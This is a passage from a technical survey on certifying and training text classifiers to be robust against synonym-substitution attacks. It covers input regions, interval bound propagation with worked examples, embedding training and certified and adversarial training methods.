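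In the SST experiments, the first layer is a convolution over five neighbouring words, so this method computes its bounds after the network has combined several words. This works because each vertex contains only one changed word. From the second layer on, Huang and colleagues also use boxes.

### When the simplex beats the box

For a linear score, it is easy to calculate how much each region overestimates the worst-case drop in score. Suppose that every word has one substitute and a single number as its embedding, and that δ = 3. Swapping the three most sensitive words lowers the score by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and swapping any other word lowers it by 0.1. The true worst case is the sum of the three largest drops, which is 1.8. The box gives the sum of the drops at all positions, which is 1.8 plus 0.1 for each remaining word. The simplex gives three times the largest single drop, which is 2.7,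 because its worst vertex is three times as far from x₀ as the worst single-swap sentence.

| Region | Largest possible loss | Text of 20 words | Text of 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hull for δ = 3 | Sum of the 3 largest losses | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Simplex | 3 times the largest loss | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Box | Sum of all losses | 3.5 | 2.5 |

If the original score is 3, the simplex can certify the 20-word text but the box can't. The box is slightly tighter for the shorter text. In general, the simplex works best when the text is long, the budget is small and no single word matters much more than the others.

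The exact hull has since proved manageable in a closely related setting. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) study attacks that change up to t pixels of an image, and note that their results carry over to replacing up to t words. They prove that the convex hull of the images these attacks can produce is the intersection of the full box with a stretched polytope similar to the simplex. Minimizing a linear function over this hull requires only the t most harmful changes, as in the first row of the table, and takes time that grows linearly with the number of inputs.

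In one small example, an attacker may change two of three inputs. The lower bound for one neuron is −12 with the box, −19.15 with the stretched polytope and −10.6 with the exact hull. Only the exact hull is tight enough to prove the desired property of the network's output.

For text, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen put a box around the vectors that may replace each word and allow every point in that box. Their hull is exact for this larger set, so it enforces the budget exactly but still has the diagonal problem within each word. For a linear score, one could avoid this by computing the loss for each real substitute, keeping the largest loss at each position, and adding up the t largest of these.

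Their results also show that a region's volume is a poor guide to the quality of its bounds. As the number of inputs grows, the volume of the stretched polytope becomes almost equal to that of the exact hull, while the box becomes many times larger than both. But in experiments on image classifiers with budgets above four pixels, the box certified more cases than the polytope. The polytope has long, thin spikes that take up little volume but reach far from the original input, and a linear function can have its minimum at the tip of a spike.

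Even a tight input region may not be enough to certify a robust input, because the bounds also loosen inside the network. With the exact hull and a budget of one pixel, bound propagation certified 94 of 97 robust images for one network trained on handwritten digits, but none of 94 for a larger one.

### Vectors that keep synonyms together

All of these regions shrink when the vectors of the allowed substitutes move closer together. Huang and colleagues could verify very few sentences for normally trained networks, and suspected that distant synonyms were making the simplex too large. To test this, they replaced the classifier's GloVe input vectors with counter-fitted ones, but still took the allowed substitutes from PPDB.

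Interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes limits layer by layer, could verify up to 33.2% more SST examples. The largest gain was for a normally trained network and a budget of one swap, but the gains for two and three swaps were also substantial. Accuracy under the exhaustive check improved too, so the classifier had become more robust as well as easier to certify. Accuracy on unaltered text fell slightly.

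This was a favourable test for counter-fitting. The synonym pairs used for counter-fitting and the attacker's substitutes both came from PPDB, so counter-fitting had probably moved many of the attacker's word pairs closer together. The benefit could be smaller with substitutes from another source.

Later work trained the vectors for robustness. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) used the convex hull of a word's substitutes in training, and found that the resulting vectors made a classifier more robust even without any other defence. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022) added a triplet loss, which pulls each word towards its synonyms and pushes it away from other randomly chosen words. Both papers tested their defences with attacks and gave no certificates.

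### Training the vectors for small boxes

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, adapted the triplet loss to certification in a method called Embedding Interval Bound Constraint (EIBC). The method is based on how IBP changes interval widths. A linear layer with weight matrix W turns intervals of widths r into intervals of widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, and an activation function like ReLU never makes an interval wider. Applying this to every layer, they show that for a fixed network the widths of the logit intervals are at most a constant matrix times the widths of the input boxes. Smaller input boxes therefore lower this limit.

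The condition that the network is fixed is important. If we halve all the word vectors and double the weights of the first layer, every box becomes half as wide, but the classifier and its logit bounds stay the same. What counts is how close synonyms are in comparison with other words, so EIBC needs a second term that keeps different words apart. The loss for a word w is

L(w) = ‖ max over w′ ∈ S(w) of |φ(w) − φ(w′)| ‖ₚ − (1/M) Σ min(‖φ(w) − φ(v)‖ₚ, α) + α

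The first term takes the maximum separately for each coordinate to measure how far the synonyms spread from w along each axis, and the norm combines these maxima into one number. The sum runs over M words v drawn at random from the vocabulary, where M is the largest number of synonyms a word may have. The constant α, set to 10, stops the loss from pushing words further apart once they are far enough from each other.

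The choice of norm strongly affects certified accuracy. On IMDB, the full method reached 84.78% with p = 1, which adds up the spreads of all coordinates, 81.47% with p = 2, and 60.60% with p = ∞, which counts only the largest spread. Wang and colleagues attribute the last result to this norm constraining only one coordinate at a time. The three diagonal synonyms suggest another possible reason. Measured from the middle word, the spread is 1 in both coordinates before the rotation, and √2 and 0 after it. With p = 1, the loss term falls from 2 to about 1.41, which favours the rotated position, where the box is tight. With p = 2, it is about 1.41 in both positions. With p = ∞, it rises from 1 to about 1.41, which favours the diagonal position.

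Wang and colleagues combined EIBC with two kinds of training. In the first, they trained the word vectors for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), froze them, and then trained the classifier normally for one epoch. More epochs of normal training lowered the certified accuracy. In the second, they trained the vectors with EIBC and the classifier with IBP at the same time, which took half as many epochs as IBP alone. All versions use a CNN with filters of three sizes and, as in the work of Jia and colleagues, a linear layer before the convolution, so the reported gains are in addition to any gains from that learned word layer. The experiments used IMDB, the two-class SST and a large set of Yelp reviews.

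| Training | Certified accuracy, IMDB | Yelp | SST, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
| EIBC, then one normal epoch | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
| EIBC with IBP | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

The second row is perhaps the most surprising. With suitable word vectors, a classifier that has had no certified training of its own comes close to IBP's results and does slightly better on Yelp.

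Part of the IMDB figure comes from the choice of vocabulary. Jia and colleagues had deleted words missing from the counter-fitted table, but Wang and colleagues kept them because deleting them would have left some short Yelp reviews empty. When Wang and colleagues repeated the IMDB experiment with the smaller vocabulary, EIBC with IBP fell to 82.40% and IBP alone to 76.16%. This reduced EIBC's advantage from about eight percentage points to about six.

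If the distance limit α is very small, all words end up close together, and accuracy on unaltered text drops sharply because the classifier can hardly distinguish them. Increasing α improves this accuracy but also spreads synonyms out, and certified accuracy eventually falls.

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the defender doesn't know all the substitutes. They trained with only a fraction of each word's synonyms, from 10% to 70%, and certified against the full list. As the fraction decreased, certified accuracy dropped quickly with IBP alone but stayed fairly stable with EIBC followed by normal training. A plausible explanation is that synonym lists overlap. If the vectors for "film" and "picture" both move towards "movie", they also move towards each other, even if that pair was left out of training.

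## Propagating intervals through a text classifier

Once a method has a box around the vectors each word may take, it must bound the logits the network can produce from inputs in those boxes. IBP does this one operation at a time, from the input boxes to the logits. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) gives the rules for linear layers and activation functions, which are enough for feedforward networks and CNNs. Jia and colleagues added rules for products and for the softmax, which LSTMs and attention need.

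IBP is sound if every rule is sound, meaning that the rule's output interval contains every result that inputs within their intervals can produce. If the true inputs of an operation lie within their intervals, then so does its true output, and the same argument applies to the next operation. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) defines the interval version of a whole network from rules for its smallest parts. A new architecture therefore only needs new rules for the operations it adds.

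### Linear layers, activations and pooling

A linear layer computes Wv + b from an input vector v. Let μ be the centre of the input box, which is the average of its lower and upper limits, and let r be its radius, which is half the difference between them. Coordinate vⱼ can move at most rⱼ from its centre, and this moves output i by at most |Wᵢⱼ| · rⱼ. Since the coordinates of a box are independent, they can all move in the most harmful direction at once, so these effects add up. The centre and radius of the output are

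μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| again contains the absolute values of the weights. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. Some point of the input box reaches each of these limits, so the rule is exact for each output taken separately. It takes two matrix multiplications, whereas working directly with the lower and upper limits would take four. A convolution is also linear, so the same rule covers the filters of a CNN.

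Common activation functions such as ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input grows. The endpoints of an input interval therefore give the smallest and largest outputs, so an activation function σ maps [ℓ, u] to [σ(ℓ), σ(u)]. For example, ReLU maps [−0.1, 0.5] to [0, 0.5].

Average pooling is linear with positive weights, so its lower limit is the average of the input lower limits, and its upper limit is the average of the input upper limits. Max-over-time pooling takes the maximum of its inputs, which never falls when one of them rises. Its lower limit is therefore the largest of the input lower limits, and its upper limit is the largest of the input upper limits. For example, two windows with filter outputs in [0.1, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.4] give a max-pooled value in [0.3, 0.6].

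### A two-word sentence

Jia and colleagues certify a bag-of-words classifier on IMDB. It averages the word vectors and produces a single logit, which is positive when the classifier predicts a positive review. A version with only two numbers per word is small enough to calculate by hand.

Let the text be "great film", and let the attacker replace "great" with "superb" and "film" with "movie". The word vectors are

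- great: (1.0, 0.2)
- superb: (0.8, 0.4)
- film: (0.2, 0.4)
- movie: (0.4, 0.6)

The box for the first word is [0.8, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.4], and the box for the second is [0.2, 0.4] × [0.4, 0.6]. Averaging the two word vectors gives a vector v with v₁ in [0.5, 0.7] and v₂ in [0.3, 0.5]. The box for v has centre (0.6, 0.4) and radius 0.1 in both coordinates.

The hidden layer has two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(2v₁ − v₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−v₁ + 2v₂), and the logit is s = 2h₁ − h₂.

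| Value | Centre | Radius | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2v₁ − v₂ | 0.8 | 0.3 | [0.5, 1.1] |
| −v₁ + 2v₂ | 0.2 | 0.3 | [−0.1, 0.5] |
| h₁ | 0.8 | 0.3 | [0.5, 1.1] |
| h₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 | [0, 0.5] |
| s = 2h₁ − h₂ | 1.35 | 0.85 | [0.5, 2.2] |

The lower limit of the logit is 0.5. Since this is positive, it certifies that the classifier outputs "positive" for all four texts.

With only four texts, we can compute the true logits. They are 1.8 for "great film", 1.9 for "great movie", 0.9 for "superb film" and 1.0 for "superb movie", so the true range is [0.9, 1.9]. If the last layer also subtracted 0.7, the lowest true logit would be 0.2 and the classifier would still be robust, but IBP could not prove it because its lower limit would be −0.2.

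In this example, the whole gap comes from the boxes around the words. The limit of 0.5 is reached at the average vector (0.5, 0.5), which would require a second word with the first coordinate of "film" and the second coordinate of "movie". The later layers add no further error, although in most networks they do.

### Products and attention

An LSTM multiplies its state by gates. Both the state and the gates depend on the text, so each has an interval. For a fixed y, the product xy is linear in x and so takes its extreme values at the ends of the interval for x. The same holds with x and y exchanged. The extreme values of the product must therefore be among the four products of the endpoints:

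lower limit = min(ℓₓℓᵧ, ℓₓuᵧ, uₓℓᵧ, uₓuᵧ)

upper limit = max(ℓₓℓᵧ, ℓₓuᵧ, uₓℓᵧ, uₓuᵧ)

For example, if a gate lies in [0.2, 0.9] and a state lies in [−1, 2], the four products of their endpoints are −0.2, 0.4, −0.9 and 1.8, so their product lies in [−0.9, 1.8].

Attention scores are usually dot products of two vectors that both depend on the text. IBP bounds each coordinate product with the four-product rule, then adds up the lower limits and the upper limits separately. The linear rule doesn't apply because it needs one factor to be a fixed weight.

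The softmax then turns the scores z(1), …, z(m) into weights that add up to 1. The weight of word c rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises. Its upper limit therefore combines its own highest score with the lowest scores of all the others:

upper limit of weight c = exp(u(c)) / [ exp(u(c)) + Σ over j ≠ c of exp(ℓ(j)) ]

Exchanging u and ℓ gives the lower limit. Exponentials of large scores can exceed the range of numbers a computer can store, so Jia and colleagues calculate the logarithms of these limits first and exponentiate at the end.

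Each of these limits is exact for a single weight, but together they don't enforce that the weights add up to 1. Suppose a model attends to two words whose scores both lie in [0, 1]. Each weight then lies in about [0.27, 0.73]. If both words have the value 1, their weighted average is always 1, but IBP adds the two intervals and gets [0.54, 1.46].

### The final test

For a classifier with one logit per class, the certificate requires the lower limit of the correct class y to exceed the upper limit of every other class:

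ℓ(y) > u(c) for every c ≠ y

The smallest of the differences ℓ(y) − u(c) is a lower bound on the worst-case margin M(x). When a classifier has a single logit, as in the two-word example, the prediction is certified if the interval lies entirely on the correct side of zero.

Gowal and colleagues tighten the test for several classes by bounding the difference between two logits instead of each logit separately. This difference is a linear function of the last hidden layer, with weights equal to the difference between the two classes' weights, so IBP can bound it directly. Suppose a hidden value h lies in [0, 3], the correct class has the logit h + 0.5, and its rival has the logit h. The separate intervals, [0.5, 3.5] and [0, 3], overlap, so the simple test fails. Subtracting the weights first removes h and leaves a margin of exactly 0.5. In their experiments on images, this change gave a small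 but consistent improvement.

All these rules assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A strict proof therefore also requires rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Otherwise, a tiny positive margin might be a rounding error.

### The cost of a certificate

An ordinary forward pass computes one number for each value in the network, and IBP computes two. A certificate therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes, regardless of how many texts the perturbation set contains. An exhaustive check requires one pass per text. The input stage of IBP adds some work, because the network has to process the vectors of all the substitutes before it computes the first limits.

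Jia and colleagues compared the running times of IBP and the genetic attack on a CNN they had trained for certification. Computing certificates for 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than 3 hours on the same reviews. However, a successful attack produces a misclassified text, which IBP never does.

### Where the looseness comes from

Consider a small network with a single input x in [0, 3] and the output

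y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

For x between 0 and 1, the second term is 0 and y equals x. Above 1, both terms rise at the same rate and y stays at 1, so the true range of y is [0, 1]. IBP computes [0, 3] for the first term and [0, 2] for the second. It then subtracts the second term's largest value from the first term's smallest to get the lower bound, and the second term's smallest value from the first term's largest to get the upper bound, which gives [−2, 3]. For y to reach −2, x would have to be 0 in the first term and 3 in the second.

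The dependency problem arises because each rule treats its inputs as if they could vary independently, even when they all depend on the same word. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of a continuous formula in which each variable appears only once, but a neural network feeds each input to many neurons and later combines their outputs.

Cutting the input interval into pieces reduces the error. If we apply IBP separately to [0, 1], [1, 2] and [2, 3], the results are [0, 1], [0, 2] and [0, 2], so y lies in [0, 2]. This takes little computation for one number, but halving the interval for every coordinate of a single 300-dimensional word vector would produce 2^300 boxes.

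The signs of the weights determine how much error a layer adds. In the two-word example, raising v₁ raises h₁ and lowers h₂. The logit adds h₁ and subtracts h₂, so both changes raise it. If we change the logit to 2h₁ + h₂, the two changes have opposite effects on it. IBP then gives [1.0, 2.7], while the true range over the same box of average vectors is [1.5, 2.2].

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that for two linear layers without an activation function, IBP is exact for every input box only if all routes from a given input to a given output have the same sign. This restriction is severe because, if the two layers together map d inputs to d outputs and no weight is zero, only 2d − 1 of the d² overall signs between inputs and outputs can be chosen freely. With d = 300, that is 599 out of 90,000.

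### Depth and sequence length

For a stack of L linear layers and an input box of radius ε in every coordinate, Mao and colleagues compare the exact radius of the output with IBP's:

exact radius = |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε

IBP radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε

In the exact formula, positive and negative terms can cancel before we take the absolute value. IBP takes absolute values at each layer, so these terms can't cancel.

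The excess width of IBP's intervals grows quickly when every layer maps (v₁, v₂) to ((v₁ + v₂)/√2, (v₁ − v₂)/√2). Applying this map twice returns the original vector, so after any even number of layers the true radius equals the initial radius. But IBP multiplies the radius by √2 at every layer, so after 20 layers its intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

Randomly initialised networks behave similarly. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the exact radius divided by the IBP radius, so a value of 1 means that IBP is exact. For two random linear layers with 500 hidden units between them, the ratio of the expected radii is about 0.056, so IBP's intervals are about 18 times too wide. The ratio falls at least exponentially with depth, and is below 0.0002 for six layers of this width. ReLU networks showed the same exponential decline in experiments.

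Scaling all the weights down doesn't help, because it shrinks both radii equally. The absolute width of the intervals is a separate problem that does depend on the scale of the weights. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) reports that standard initialisation methods, designed for ordinary training, can make certified bounds explode.

A recurrent network applies the same layer once per word, so a long text has the same effect as many layers. If the state update were the two-number layer above, IBP's intervals would be 2^100 (about 10^30) times too wide after 200 words.

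An LSTM limits this growth to some extent. It updates its state c with

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

where fₜ and iₜ are gates between 0 and 1, and gₜ is new information between −1 and 1. A forget gate f with the fixed value 0.5 would halve the width of the old state's interval at every step. However, when the gate itself is uncertain, the product can become wider than the state was. With a state in [9, 10] and a gate in [0.4, 0.6], the result lies in [3.6, 6]. The gate and the state also both depend on earlier words, but IBP treats them as independent. Since the activation functions cap the gates and outputs, their intervals can't grow forever, but an interval that covers the whole possible range is of no use for a proof.

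Jia and colleagues tested whether long computation paths make certification impossible. They trained an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a three- to ten-word sequence were the same. The attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After certified training, IBP certified the correct answer on all 1,000 test sequences. An LSTM can therefore learn to preserve information despite many uncertain inputs, at least over ten steps, though an average IMDB review has more than 200 words.

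The bag-of-words model avoids this kind of growth because the radius of an average is the average of the radii. A longer text widens the averaged vector's box only if its words have wider boxes.

### A limit for every choice of weights

Different weights may give a network tighter bounds, but for some classification problems no choice of weights makes the bounds tight enough to verify robustness. Mirman and colleagues consider networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, whose output must alternate between −1 and 1 at the points 2, 4, 6 and so on. To be robust, a network must keep the correct sign within some radius α of every point. They prove that IBP cannot verify this for any such network once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, where the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 0.5, IBP fails at nine points, even though networks with one hidden layer can classify them robustly.

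A proof for feedforward ReLU networks of any depth shows that three points are enough to make IBP fail if it has to verify regions that come arbitrarily close to the neighbouring class. This is a worst-case result for artificial data, so it doesn't show how often text classifiers reach such a limit. But it does rule out a general method of rewriting every robust classifier into one that IBP can verify.

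### Normally trained classifiers

IBP certifies almost no robustness for classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Jia and colleagues tested such classifiers with both IBP and the genetic attack on 1,000 IMDB test reviews and the whole SNLI test set.

| Normally trained classifier | Certified accuracy with IBP | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, IMDB | 0.8% | 9.6% |
| CNN, IMDB | 0.1% | 7.9% |
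| LSTM, IMDB | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Bag of words, SNLI | 2.3% | 40.5% |
| Decomposable attention, SNLI | 1.4% | 40.3% |

Better bounds would have made little difference on IMDB, because few reviews survived the attack. The main problem was that the classifiers were not robust. On SNLI, loose bounds, attacks that missed errors, or both could explain the gap of almost 40 percentage points.

Exhaustive checks by Huang and colleagues distinguish between these explanations for one normally trained CNN on SST. For 69.8% of the test sentences, the classifier was correct on every variant with up to three synonym swaps. IBP still failed to verify most of these sentences because its bounds were too loose.

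Tighter bounding methods exist, but they take more computation and can't certify a classifier that does change its answer. Changing the weights can address both problems. Mao and colleagues found that the tightness of a small image classifier was 0.001 after training on adversarial examples and 0.803 after training on IBP's own bounds. Gowal and colleagues also compared IBP with an exact solver, run with a time limit, on networks trained with IBP. In one test on handwritten digits, IBP could not rule out errors on 8.21% of the images, and the solver, which needs far more computation, reduced this only to 8.05%.

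## Training a classifier so that it can be certified

Certified training lowers both the classifier's loss on the training texts and an upper bound on the loss that any allowed substitution could cause. The loss is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. Because IBP computes the upper bound, the network learns weights for which IBP's bounds are tight.

### The objective

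The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax assigns to the correct class y:

CE(z, y) = −log [ exp(z(y)) / Σ over c of exp(z(c)) ]

It falls when the correct logit rises and grows when any other logit rises. Given IBP's limits on each logit, the largest possible loss therefore occurs when the correct logit is at its lower limit and all the others are at their upper limits. These worst-case logits are

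ẑ(y) = ℓ(y)

ẑ(c) = u(c) for every c ≠ y

There may be no text that produces this combination, because the limits of different logits can come from different texts. But no text in B(x) can have a higher loss than CE(ẑ, y). The objective for one training example is a weighted sum of the two losses:

L = (1 − κ) · CE(z, y) + κ · CE(ẑ, y)

The weight κ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value puts more emphasis on the worst case. Jia and colleagues use κ in this sense, but Huang and colleagues use it for the weight of the ordinary loss, and Wang and colleagues write β instead of κ. With κ as defined here, Jia and colleagues end training at 0.8 on IMDB and 0.5 on SNLI, and Huang and colleagues raise κ from 0 to 0.75. Wang and colleagues raise it from 0 to 1, which puts no weight on the ordinary loss by the end of training.

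If CE(ẑ, y) is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has more than half of the probability even at the worst-case logits. The lower limit on its logit then exceeds the upper limit on every other class's logit, which is the condition for a certificate.

### Gradient descent through the bounds

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, finds these directions for any chain of operations with usable derivatives. IBP uses only such operations, namely multiplications by W and |W|, activation functions, minima and maxima. Backpropagation therefore works on the worst-case loss as it does on the ordinary one.

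The two-word classifier for "great film" shows how the two losses differ. Its logit is s = 2h₁ − h₂, and the loss for a positive review is log(1 + exp(−s)). On the unaltered text, h₁ is 0.9 and h₂ is 0, which gives a logit of 1.8 and a loss of 0.15. Because h₂ is 0, its weight of −1 has no effect on this loss, so ordinary training on this example would not change it.

The worst-case loss does depend on the weight of h₂. IBP's intervals are [0.5, 1.1] for h₁ and [0, 0.5] for h₂, so the lower limit of the logit is 2 · 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the worst-case loss is 0.47. If training changes the weight from −1 to −0.5, the lower limit rises to 0.75 and the worst-case loss falls to 0.39. The lowest true logit among the four texts also rises, from 0.9 to 1.05, so the classifier is more robust. The gap between the true minimum and IBP's lower limit narrows from 0.4 to 0.3.

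A network can also lower its worst-case loss in an unhelpful way, by ignoring the text. A two-class network that gives both classes equal probability for every input has perfectly tight bounds and a loss of 0.69. An untrained network with very loose bounds can have a far higher worst-case loss, so gradient descent may move it towards a constant output.

### Growing the box

Gowal and colleagues found, in their work on images, that training goes better when the allowed perturbations start small. Jia and colleagues do the same with words by shrinking each box towards the vector of the original word:

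ℓᵢⱼ(ε) = φ(xᵢ)ⱼ − ε · (φ(xᵢ)ⱼ − ℓᵢⱼ)

uᵢⱼ(ε) = φ(xᵢ)ⱼ + ε · (uᵢⱼ − φ(xᵢ)ⱼ)

The box is a single point at ε = 0, where the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss, and grows to its full size at ε = 1. In between, it may contain none of the substitutes. For example, the half-size box for "great", at (1.0, 0.2), is [0.9, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3], which leaves out "superb" at (0.8, 0.4). Bounds from a shrunken box are therefore useful only for training and can't certify anything about the full substitution set.

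Jia and colleagues raised ε from 0 to 1 and κ from 0 to its final value in equal steps, over 20 to 50 epochs depending on the model and dataset. They then kept training at the final values and used certified accuracy on the development set to decide when to stop. To find out which part of the schedule matters, they trained IMDB classifiers with ε, κ or both at the final value from the start. The table shows certified accuracy on 1,000 development reviews.

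| Schedule | Bag of words | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ε and κ grow | 68.8% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| ε fixed at 1, κ grows | 46.6% | 67.6% | 43.7% |
| κ fixed, ε grows | 69.8% | 74.5% | 63.0% |
| Both fixed | 66.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

Starting with full-size boxes lowered the CNN's score by about five percentage points and the other two models' scores by around 20. Fixing κ did not lower the scores and may have raised them slightly, although differences of a point or two on 1,000 reviews could be due to chance.

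In the last row, however, where κ is fixed as well, the bag-of-words model and the LSTM lose only a few points from starting at full size. So these two models do worst when the box is full-size from the start but its loss counts for little at first and then gradually more. Jia and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the early epochs produce weights that suit the ordinary loss but have very loose bounds, and later training can't easily move away from them.

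But some ordinary training at the beginning can also be necessary. For the artificial task of remembering the first word of a sequence, Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM for 50 epochs on the ordinary loss alone, then raised ε and κ over another 50. Without the first phase, the network got stuck in poor solutions. The right schedule seems to depend on the task and has to be found by trial and error.

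An epoch of certified training took two to four times as long as one of standard training. This is roughly as expected, because computing the bounds adds about two forward passes.

### Training on random variants

Data augmentation is a much simpler defence. It trains the classifier in the ordinary way on the training texts plus altered copies that keep the original labels. Jia and colleagues draw four variants of each text uniformly from B(x) in their main experiments and up to 64 in others.

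Random sampling can miss rare harmful combinations. Suppose a classifier makes an error only if five particular substitutes appear together, each at a position with eight substitutes. The probability that a random variant contains all five is (1/9)⁵, or about 1 in 59,000, so 64 variants will almost certainly miss the error. Training on other variants may still help, because the network can learn in general that two words are interchangeable, but this doesn't guarantee that it will treat them as interchangeable in every combination.

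Jia and colleagues used data augmentation to train the CNN whose robust accuracy could lie between 0.3% and 35.2%. Certified training, unlike data augmentation, nearly eliminated the errors that the genetic attack could cause only by changing many words.

Random augmentation falls less far short when texts are short. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* reports that it trailed the paper's defence by 46.0 percentage points on IMDB under the genetic attack, but by only 7.8 points on SNLI. Huang and colleagues found that augmentation raised accuracy on SST under the exhaustive check from 69.8% to 71.6%, with at most three synonym swaps allowed.

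### Training on the worst variant a search can find

Adversarial training replaces the random variant with a high-loss text, which an attack searches for in B(x) at each step. The network then learns to classify that text correctly. The aim is to minimise the largest loss in B(x), but the search may not find the text with that loss. Huang and colleagues use HotFlip for the search and weight the ordinary and adversarial losses equally.

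For one training example, the losses are in the following order:

loss at the text found ≤ largest loss in B(x) ≤ CE(ẑ, y)

In the "great film" example with the original weights, the largest true loss is 0.34, at "superb film". If a search stopped at "superb movie", adversarial training would use a loss of 0.31. Certified training uses a loss of 0.47.

Certified training lowers an upper limit on the loss that any allowed text can cause, so the largest true loss can never exceed that limit. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst text that its search finds, so the largest true loss can stay high if the search keeps missing worse texts. This happened in the typo experiment of Huang and colleagues, where the exhaustive check found many errors that HotFlip had missed. The disadvantage of the upper limit is that it can include losses that no allowed text can cause, and reducing these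 may lower accuracy without making the network more robust.

The search also takes time. Jia and colleagues left adversarial training out of their experiments because running an attack at every step would be too slow. Their genetic attack would take over three days to attack 25,000 training reviews once. Faster attacks such as HotFlip make adversarial training practical, but they are more likely to miss the worst variant.

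### Searching the convex hull with gradients

Adversarial training for images usually finds its examples by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This doesn't work directly for text because words are discrete. Jia and colleagues noted that allowing a continuous region around the word vectors could solve this problem. Two later methods do so, using the convex hull of the vectors of each word's substitutes.

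The first, from *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, is Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC). It represents a point in the hull by the weights of the substitutes. For the word at position i, each allowed word j gets a free number aᵢⱼ, and a softmax turns these numbers into weights:

wᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σ over k of exp(aᵢₖ)

The altered vector is the weighted average of the substitutes' vectors. Softmax weights are always positive and add up to 1, so the altered vector stays inside the hull whatever values the search gives to the numbers aᵢⱼ. The search therefore doesn't need to compute the hull's faces or move a point back inside.

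Each training step then has two parts. In the first, the network stays fixed while ten gradient steps change the numbers aᵢⱼ to maximise

β · KL(p(· | v), p(· | v̂)) − α · average over i of H(wᵢ)

v contains the original word vectors and v̂ the altered ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the class probabilities for the altered vectors differ from those for the original. H is the entropy of the weights, −Σⱼ wᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ, which is 0 if a single word has all the weight. The entropy is 0.69 for two words with equal weights and 0.06 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01. Subtracting it therefore favours points near a real word over mixtures that no attacker could submit. The constants are β = 4 and α = 10.

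In the second part, the altered point stays fixed and the network learns to classify the original text correctly while keeping its predictions for v and v̂ close together. Training also updates the word vectors. Since v̂ is a weighted average of the substitutes' vectors, the gradient reaches all of them in proportion to their weights.

For a CNN on IMDB, adding the entropy term with α = 10 raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%. Increasing α to 15 raised it further to 78.3%, but lowered accuracy under the genetic attack from 78.2% to 76.1%. A very strong preference for real words may restrict the search so much that it finds only weak attacks. Training the CNN took about an hour and a half on one graphics card.

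### Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble

The second method is from *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). It also trains on weighted averages of word vectors, but it starts from random averages and uses randomness again when it classifies a text.

For each word, the method collects the allowed substitutes and then the substitutes of those substitutes. It needs the second group because, if an attacker replaces a with b, the classifier makes its prediction by sampling from the hull around b, which may extend well outside the hull around a. Training on the larger hull of both groups prepares the network for such points.

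The method then draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative weights that add up to 1. Each word has a parameter that controls its share. An earlier version of the paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), explains that one word gets all the weight when the parameters are 0, and that the result is the plain average of all the vectors when they are infinite. Zhou and colleagues use 1.0 for direct substitutes and 0.5 for the second group, so that more distant words get less weight.

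From this random point, three gradient steps change the averaging weights to increase the loss. The network trains on the points from every step, which updates the vectors of all the words in the average together. To classify a text, the method draws 16 random versions from the smaller hulls around the input words and averages the predicted probabilities, giving more weight to confident predictions.

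Zhou and colleagues removed these parts one at a time from a CNN for IMDB. The full method was 75.4% accurate under a genetic attack without a language-model filter.

| Part removed | Change in accuracy under attack, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Substitutes of substitutes | −45.0 |
| Gradient search | −34.6 |
| Moving all the word vectors together | −12.8 |
| Averaging over random versions | −9.4 |

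Accuracy on unaltered text changed by less than two points in each case. In another test, Zhou and colleagues started the search from a random real word instead of a random mixture, and accuracy under the same attack was only 54.6%. This suggests that points that don't correspond to any word are useful in training, although ASCC benefits from staying close to real words. The two methods search differently, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

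### Why these methods give no certificate

The maximum loss over the whole hull would be enough for a certificate, because the hull contains every allowed text. But gradient steps can stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but not the highest in the hull, and three or ten steps may not get even that far. The loss they reach is therefore not a guaranteed upper limit on the loss of the allowed texts. It can be higher than the loss of every real text, since the hull also contains points that correspond to no text, or lower than the loss of a text that the search missed.

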